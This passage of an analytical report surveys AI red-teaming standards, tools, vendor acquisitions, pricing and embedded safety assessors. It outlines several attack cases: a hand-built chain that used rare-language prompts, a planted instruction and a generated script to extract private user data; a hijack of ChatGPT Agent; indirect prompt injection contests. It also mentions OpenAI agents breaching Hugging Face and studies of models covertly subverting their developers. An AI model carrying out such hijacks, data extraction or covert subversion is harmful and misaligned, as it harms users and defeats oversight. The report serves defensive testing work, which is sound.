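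Another part, TS 42119-8, will cover the quality of generative AI systems that take and produce text. Singapore proposed it to make benchmarking and red teaming more reproducible and comparable, according to MLex's *Singapore proposes global standard for generative-AI testing* (2026). ISO/IEC lists it as under development, with a working-group draft. The proposal builds on national tools such as AI Verify, so it is more closely tied to existing software than most of these documents.

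These lists, guides and standards cover what a team should look for or how it should organize its work, but none requires a particular program. ISO/IEC describes its red-teaming guidance as "technology-agnostic", which should help it outlast current tools. However, two teams could follow it exactly and still be unable to open each other's logs.

They also leave severity to judgment. According to Dheekonda and colleagues, Dreadnode's product rates each finding from "info" to "critical" based on how fully the target complied and what kind of goal the attack had. For agents, OWASP advises considering how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect persists or spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. If the shop's agent fully obeys an attacker and pays a $5 refund that staff can cancel the same day, Dreadnode's method might rate this as serious because the agent complied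 completely, while OWASP's would probably rate it as minor. The two reports could list the refund under the same OWASP risk but give it different levels of urgency.

### Partial convergence

The tools have nevertheless converged in some ways. Shen and colleagues note that PyRIT and garak package published attack methods such as Crescendo and TAP. Dreadnode's product tags its findings with categories from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS, NIST and Google, and records each attack as an OpenTelemetry trace, a format many companies already use to monitor ordinary software. If other tools adopted this format, testers could inspect attacks and normal traffic with the same programs. The tools would still need common field names, since one might label a refusal a "success" while another records it as a low-severity finding.

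Inspect is the best candidate for a common harness. AISI, METR and Meridian Labs all use or develop Inspect or the related Scout. Scout can also read records from several tracing tools, which reduces the need for a shared format. This evidence is mostly about organizations that evaluate advanced models, not companies testing their own chatbots. Yee praised Inspect's readable logs but thought it looked a little clunky for multi-turn red teaming, because its developers had designed its multi-turn support for evaluating agents.

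Some tests are much easier to share than others. For the bank's document-search assistant, OWASP recommends testing permissions in the search software directly:

1. The tester gives one group of employees exclusive access to a document and adds the document to the index in the normal way.
2. A member of the group runs a query, and the tester confirms that the search finds the document.
3. Someone outside the group runs the same query.
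4. The test fails if the second set of results contains any passage from the document.

Step 2 matters because a badly chosen query would find nothing for anyone, and the bank would wrongly conclude that its permissions work. The test doesn't need a language model to score it, and OWASP says a small adapter lets the same set of tests run on any search index. Common tests will probably spread first in areas like this, where the correct result is a matter of fact. Tests for whether a chatbot's answer about a loan is misleading will take longer to standardize.

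### The risk of shared blind spots

A complete standard set of tools would also have a drawback, because everyone who used it would miss the same weaknesses. If each of three tools finds 70% of a product's weaknesses and their misses are unrelated, a team that runs all three will miss only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. If the tools all use the same attacks and the same scorer, the team will miss 30%. An attacker who found one of the missed weaknesses could try it on every product that had passed the standard test.

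Existing tools overlap, so running several of them gives less protection than the first figure suggests. OWASP warns that tools for attacking classifiers often consist of published attacks and may not protect against new ones. Scorers based on language models also tend to make the same mistakes.

Developers could also train their products on a public standard test. The best guardrail in Young's tests did much worse on new prompts than on public ones, possibly because its developers had trained it on the public ones. A product trained this way could pass a fixed test without becoming much safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the human element of red teaming crucial, and people who look for attacks outside the standard set would matter more if every developer knew what was in it.

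These objections apply to shared attacks and scorers. Shared connections and logs carry much less risk. They could even reveal blind spots, because a second team could rescore the first team's results with a different scorer. But the log format would have to be broad enough. If it had no field for tool calls, for example, anyone relying on it would miss the refund that the shop's agent paid without mentioning it.

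## Red teaming as a product and as a capability, 2024–2026

AI red teaming has features of both a product and a capability. Payroll software is a product category, since buyers can choose among independent sellers, pay from a dedicated budget, and compare products by shared criteria. Fraud investigation is closer to a capability, because investigators use software but clients mainly pay for their judgment. Without shared logs and severity ratings for AI red teaming, a company that buys a tool also accepts the seller's rules for what counts as a failure, which makes the choice harder.

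### Sellers and their owners

In June 2026 CyberSecTools, a directory of security software, listed 43 tools under AI red teaming, 40 commercial and three free. Agent Security Index listed only 16 in November, ten of them open source. CyberSecTools defines the category more loosely and includes a practice site with hacking puzzles and a chatbot simulator that also produces training data. Because it lists so few free tools, it is a poor guide to how much of the field is commercial.

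Fewer red-teaming vendors are now independent. Of the six commercial platforms in the Agent Security Index, Mindgard, Adversa AI and Gray Swan have no parent company. Zscaler has bought SPLX, Anaconda has bought Enkrypt AI, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy Dreadnode. OpenAI now owns Promptfoo, which has more GitHub stars than any other open-source tool in the index. The table also includes companies that make guardrails or monitoring tools, because the acquirers are combining these products with red teaming.

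| Company | Buyer | Deal announced | What became of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 16, 2025 | Guardrails for the Falcon security platform |
| SPLX | Zscaler | November 3, 2025 | Still listed under its own name |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 9, 2026 | Going into OpenAI's Frontier platform; the open-source version continues |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August 4, 2026 | Part of the Anaconda Platform; its own plans are still on sale |
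| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November 3, 2026 (not yet closed) | To become automated testing on Falcon |
| Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | November 3, 2026 (not yet closed) | To become Falcon Observe, a monitoring tool |
| Lakera | Check Point | Before November 2026 | Lakera Guard is now Check Point AI Guardrails |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Before November 2026 | Now F5 AI Guardrails |

Some of these products have lost their separate identity. CalypsoAI's web address now leads to F5, according to Agent Security Index. Enkrypt AI has changed more gradually. SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* reported that Enkrypt AI's products, plans and support would stay the same while it and Anaconda worked on a unified platform. By October, Anaconda was offering red teaming and guardrails alongside software packages and coding agents, according to Help Net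 Security's *Anaconda combines agent swarms with autonomous security testing* (2026).

CrowdStrike is connecting testing and protection most directly. It bought Pangea to protect the prompts that employees and applications send to AI systems (CrowdStrike, 2025), and it plans to turn Dreadnode's findings into recommended rules for Falcon Guardian, which protects systems in use (CrowdStrike, 2026). This should shorten the time between finding a weakness and blocking it. But if Falcon Guardian has been tuned to Dreadnode's attacks, later tests with those attacks could be less informative, and the customer would need a second source of attacks.

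The acquisitions are ambiguous evidence that AI red teaming is a separate product category. They show that large companies expect demand. CrowdStrike did not disclose the purchase prices, but The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike buys Fiddler, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (2026) cites reports of about $95 million for Dreadnode, founded in 2023, and about $400 million for Fiddler. However, TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike to Buy Pangea, Targets Complete AI Lifecycle Protection* (2025) describes a trend of established vendors absorbing specialists. A company that already pays for CrowdStrike's Falcon security platform may never shop for a red-teaming tool, because the platform will include one.

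### Budgets and prices

There is little evidence that organizations have separate budgets for red teaming. CyberSecTools describes the usual buyers as heads of security and application security who already run a secure development process and need an equivalent for AI. If so, the money probably comes from existing security budgets, though this description is one directory's impression rather than a survey of spending.

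Enkrypt AI is the only one of the six commercial platforms that publishes its prices. It has a free plan, a Launch plan for $149 a month, a Scale plan for $1,499 a month, and custom terms for large companies. Sellers use free versions to attract customers. Sacra, which researches private companies for investors, describes Promptfoo's free tool as the company's main way of finding customers. In December 2026, Anaconda launched AI SafetyCheck, which tests chatbots and agent tools. It is free for a limited number of uses, and the full Enkrypt AI product requires a subscription, according to Help Net Security's *Anaconda Vulnerability Remediation tests Python security fixes in customer environments* (2026).

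The subscription may be a small part of the cost. Suppose the shop takes the Launch plan, and a tester spends 20 hours a month maintaining the safe copy of its systems, checking flagged answers and explaining the failures to developers. At $75 an hour, the tester costs $18,000 a year and the software $1,788, or about 9% of the total. The Scale plan costs $1,350 a month more, so it would have to save 18 of the tester's 20 hours to pay for itself through saved labor alone. With a free tool, the shop would avoid the subscription fee, but the tester would still work the same hours.

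### Comparing the products

Buyers have little evidence for comparing products. Agent Security Index lists owners, prices and features, but it has not yet published lab results. The sellers' own numbers are hard to interpret. Dheekonda and colleagues counted more than 45 attack methods in Dreadnode's product in May 2026. In November, Agent Security Index listed more than 70 attack strategies for it, and CrowdStrike listed more than 100. The product may have grown, but a seller can also raise the number by counting variants separately. Anaconda advertises more than 300 attack categories, but it doesn't necessarily cover more than Dreadnode, because one strategy, such as recasting a request as a play scene, can be used for many categories of harm.

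Enkrypt AI's research on MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through a shared protocol, has the same problem. In August the company reported that it had scanned more than 268,000 tools on about 25,000 servers in two months and found vulnerabilities in 73% of the servers. In October, Anaconda gave the same totals but said the work took four months. By December the figure was 48% of more than 64,000 servers. The later scan may have covered safer servers or used a different definition of a vulnerability. Either way, the percentages come from a business that sells the remedy, and they are weak evidence of how risky a particular company's tools are.

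A fair comparison would need a target with known flaws. The shop could plant ten flaws in the safe copy of its refund system, such as a lookup tool that does not check who is asking. It would give each product the same access and time, then count the flaws found and the false alarms. This would take more staff time, and the ranking might not hold for a different system, such as a bank's document search.

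Shared buying criteria are more developed. The directories Agent Security Index and CyberSecTools both advise buyers to check whether a tool can test the live application, whether its findings map to a recognized framework such as OWASP's lists, and whether it can run automatically as part of software development. Agent Security Index also recommends checking whether the tool covers indirect prompt injection and multi-turn conversations, while CyberSecTools includes how it scores and reproduces its findings. OWASP also has a guide for buyers.

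These criteria would rule out a poor product but may not help a buyer choose between good ones. CrowdStrike already claims that Dreadnode meets most of them. Neither directory specifically advises buyers to ask for a scorer's error rates, although the choice of scorer can change a success rate by tens of percentage points.

### OpenAI's ownership of Promptfoo

Most of the buyers in the table sell security software, but OpenAI sells models that customers test with Promptfoo. OpenAI (2026) plans to build Promptfoo's security testing into Frontier, its platform for companies' agents, while continuing the open-source project. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to keep supporting models from many providers. They reported more than 350,000 users to date, 130,000 of them active each month, and teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500. These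 are the company's own figures, but they suggest that any bias in the tool could affect many tests.

OpenAI has kept Promptfoo open source so far. The repository still carries the permissive MIT license, and a new version came out in October, more than seven months after the announcement. Critics worry more about gradual changes. TinyFish, a software vendor's newsletter, argues that developers valued Promptfoo because it was independent. It also reports that the default red-team scorer runs on GPT-5, and that OpenAI has announced no separation between the open-source project and its commercial platform.

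A scorer made by the developer of one target model could unintentionally bias a comparison if it makes different mistakes on that model than on a competitor's. The bias could favor either model. Testers can check for it by comparing the scorer's results with human scores on a sample of answers from both models.

Other forms of influence would be harder to detect. OpenAI can decide which attacks Promptfoo's staff develop next, which providers' connections they fix first, and whether a new feature goes into the free tool or only into Frontier. The MIT license lets anyone copy the existing code and develop it separately, but TinyFish points out that the project's 248 contributors would not come with the copy. An open license doesn't guarantee maintenance either. Development of LLM Guard, an open-source guardrail toolkit with a parent company, stopped in 2026, and its repository became read-only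 on July 9.

Two other model developers owned testing tools before OpenAI did: Microsoft owns PyRIT and NVIDIA owns garak. Anthropic instead handed Petri to Meridian Labs. Ownership matters little when the shop tests its own chatbot, because a confirmed leak of a customer's address is a failure whoever made the tool. It matters much more if the shop uses Promptfoo to choose between a model from OpenAI and one from a competitor. In that case, the shop should use a second tool, or at least a second scorer.

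### Free software and skilled testers

PyRIT, garak and Inspect are free, so most companies can get capable red-teaming software without buying a product. According to CyberSecTools, commercial tools are worth paying for when a company needs continuous testing of many models, or reports that will satisfy auditors and the board. That is a good reason to buy reporting software, but the company still needs someone who can decide what to attack and recognize a serious failure.

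Microsoft's experience is the most detailed evidence that this work depends on people. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn against using tools such as PyRIT to take people out of the process. Their team identifies risks and product teams develop the fixes, so even a complete red-teaming service would leave the fixes to someone else.

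In one operation, testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompts in a less common language to learn about the system's internal functions. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script to run those functions, and used the script to extract private user data. They wrote the prompts by hand and tailored the steps to that system. A scan of the model alone would have missed this attack.

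The team also tested how chatbots respond to users who have lost a loved one or express an intention to harm themselves. It is working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for distinguishing acceptable answers from risky ones. In another operation, it tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stages of training had used only English, but refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over to the other languages surprisingly well. Bullwinkel and colleagues still think testers need to reconsider what counts as harmful in each political and cultural setting, rather than just translate the prompts.

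A test by CAISI, the US government center, also depended on skilled staff. In July 2025 its experts found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent but at first thought OpenAI's protections made them useless to an attacker. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. Testers who examined the software vulnerabilities and the hijacking separately might have rated neither as serious.

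These accounts are from 2025, and attacker agents like those from NVIDIA and Dreadnode can probably now do some of the work that Microsoft's team did by hand, but people's judgment is still needed. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers judged these agents much less reliable than people. One researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The researchers were analyzing an incident, not attacking a system, but red teams also have to read long records and decide what matters.

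Gray Swan sells Shade, software for continuous testing, and Cygnal, software that protects systems in use. It also runs the Arena, where members of the public compete to break AI models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that a competition launched in October offered $300,000 in prizes and was sponsored by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants tried to hijack agents through indirect prompt injection.

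The rules require a person to direct each agent and bar anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent. These requirements are mainly for safety, so they don't show that people find better attacks than programs do. The sponsors' spending is better evidence, since these developers have their own automated attackers and still pay for human ones.

The skills required have changed since the first contest in September 2024. The most successful contestant then was a lawyer from Melbourne, and clever testers could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that testing agents takes much more technical expertise, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. He has a commercial reason to emphasize this scarcity, because Gray Swan invites its best contestants to work on testing for clients. But he also thinks an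 undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience, and the new Arena offers beginners' challenges and certificates. Training may therefore be able to reduce the shortage.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the largest AI developers have begun to give outside testers access to their internal work. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early models since GPT-4, in which outside teams use their own methods. The newer arrangements, known as embedded assessments, also let outsiders see some of a company's records and speak to some of its staff.

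In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio and Faculty have more limited roles. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, is working on an agreement that includes adversarial testing.

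Anthropic expects outside evaluators of its most advanced models to have expertise, independence from the company, enough access and the freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Software can support the evaluators' expertise, but independence, access and the freedom to publish require an agreement between organizations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. The terms vary:

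| Assessor | Task | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | METR sets priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
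| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Red teaming is only part of this work. Apollo will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage the models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong evaluations and red teaming don't lead them to do so, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Testing these claims requires training data and internal records as well as attacks. Goodfire comes closest to supplying a product, because its researchers will use the company's own platform to analyze the models.

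Critics object that OpenAI controls too much of the process. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Mother Jones, whose parent organization has sued OpenAI, notes that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo's assessors speak to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with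 the assessors.

The critics are right that a narrow scope limits what the assessors can conclude. If Apollo reported finding no subversion, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred, because the assessors might not have seen the relevant records or spoken to the person who knew where to look.

Limited staff causes a similar problem at Anthropic, even with wider access. Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Better transcript-search tools could help the team read more, but they would not resolve a conflict over who chooses the assessors, which Reuters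 reports is a concern at both companies.

### What the White House Accord asks for

Political pressure is also increasing demand for outside testing. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its promise under the Accord to have its safety controls independently assessed (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Reuters reported in December 2026 that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

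These commitments require staff and services. The auditors may use garak, Inspect or a commercial platform, but buying one would not satisfy either requirement. Auditors do not necessarily red-team a model, because they can assess a company's controls by reading its procedures, interviewing staff and checking a sample of records.

The companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027. The first contracts may therefore reflect what each company and its auditor consider adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI has already published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time to fix problems before publication. The companies will need skilled testers as well as auditors if the January standards require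 attacks on working systems. If the standards require only documented procedures, a company could pass without anyone attacking its models.
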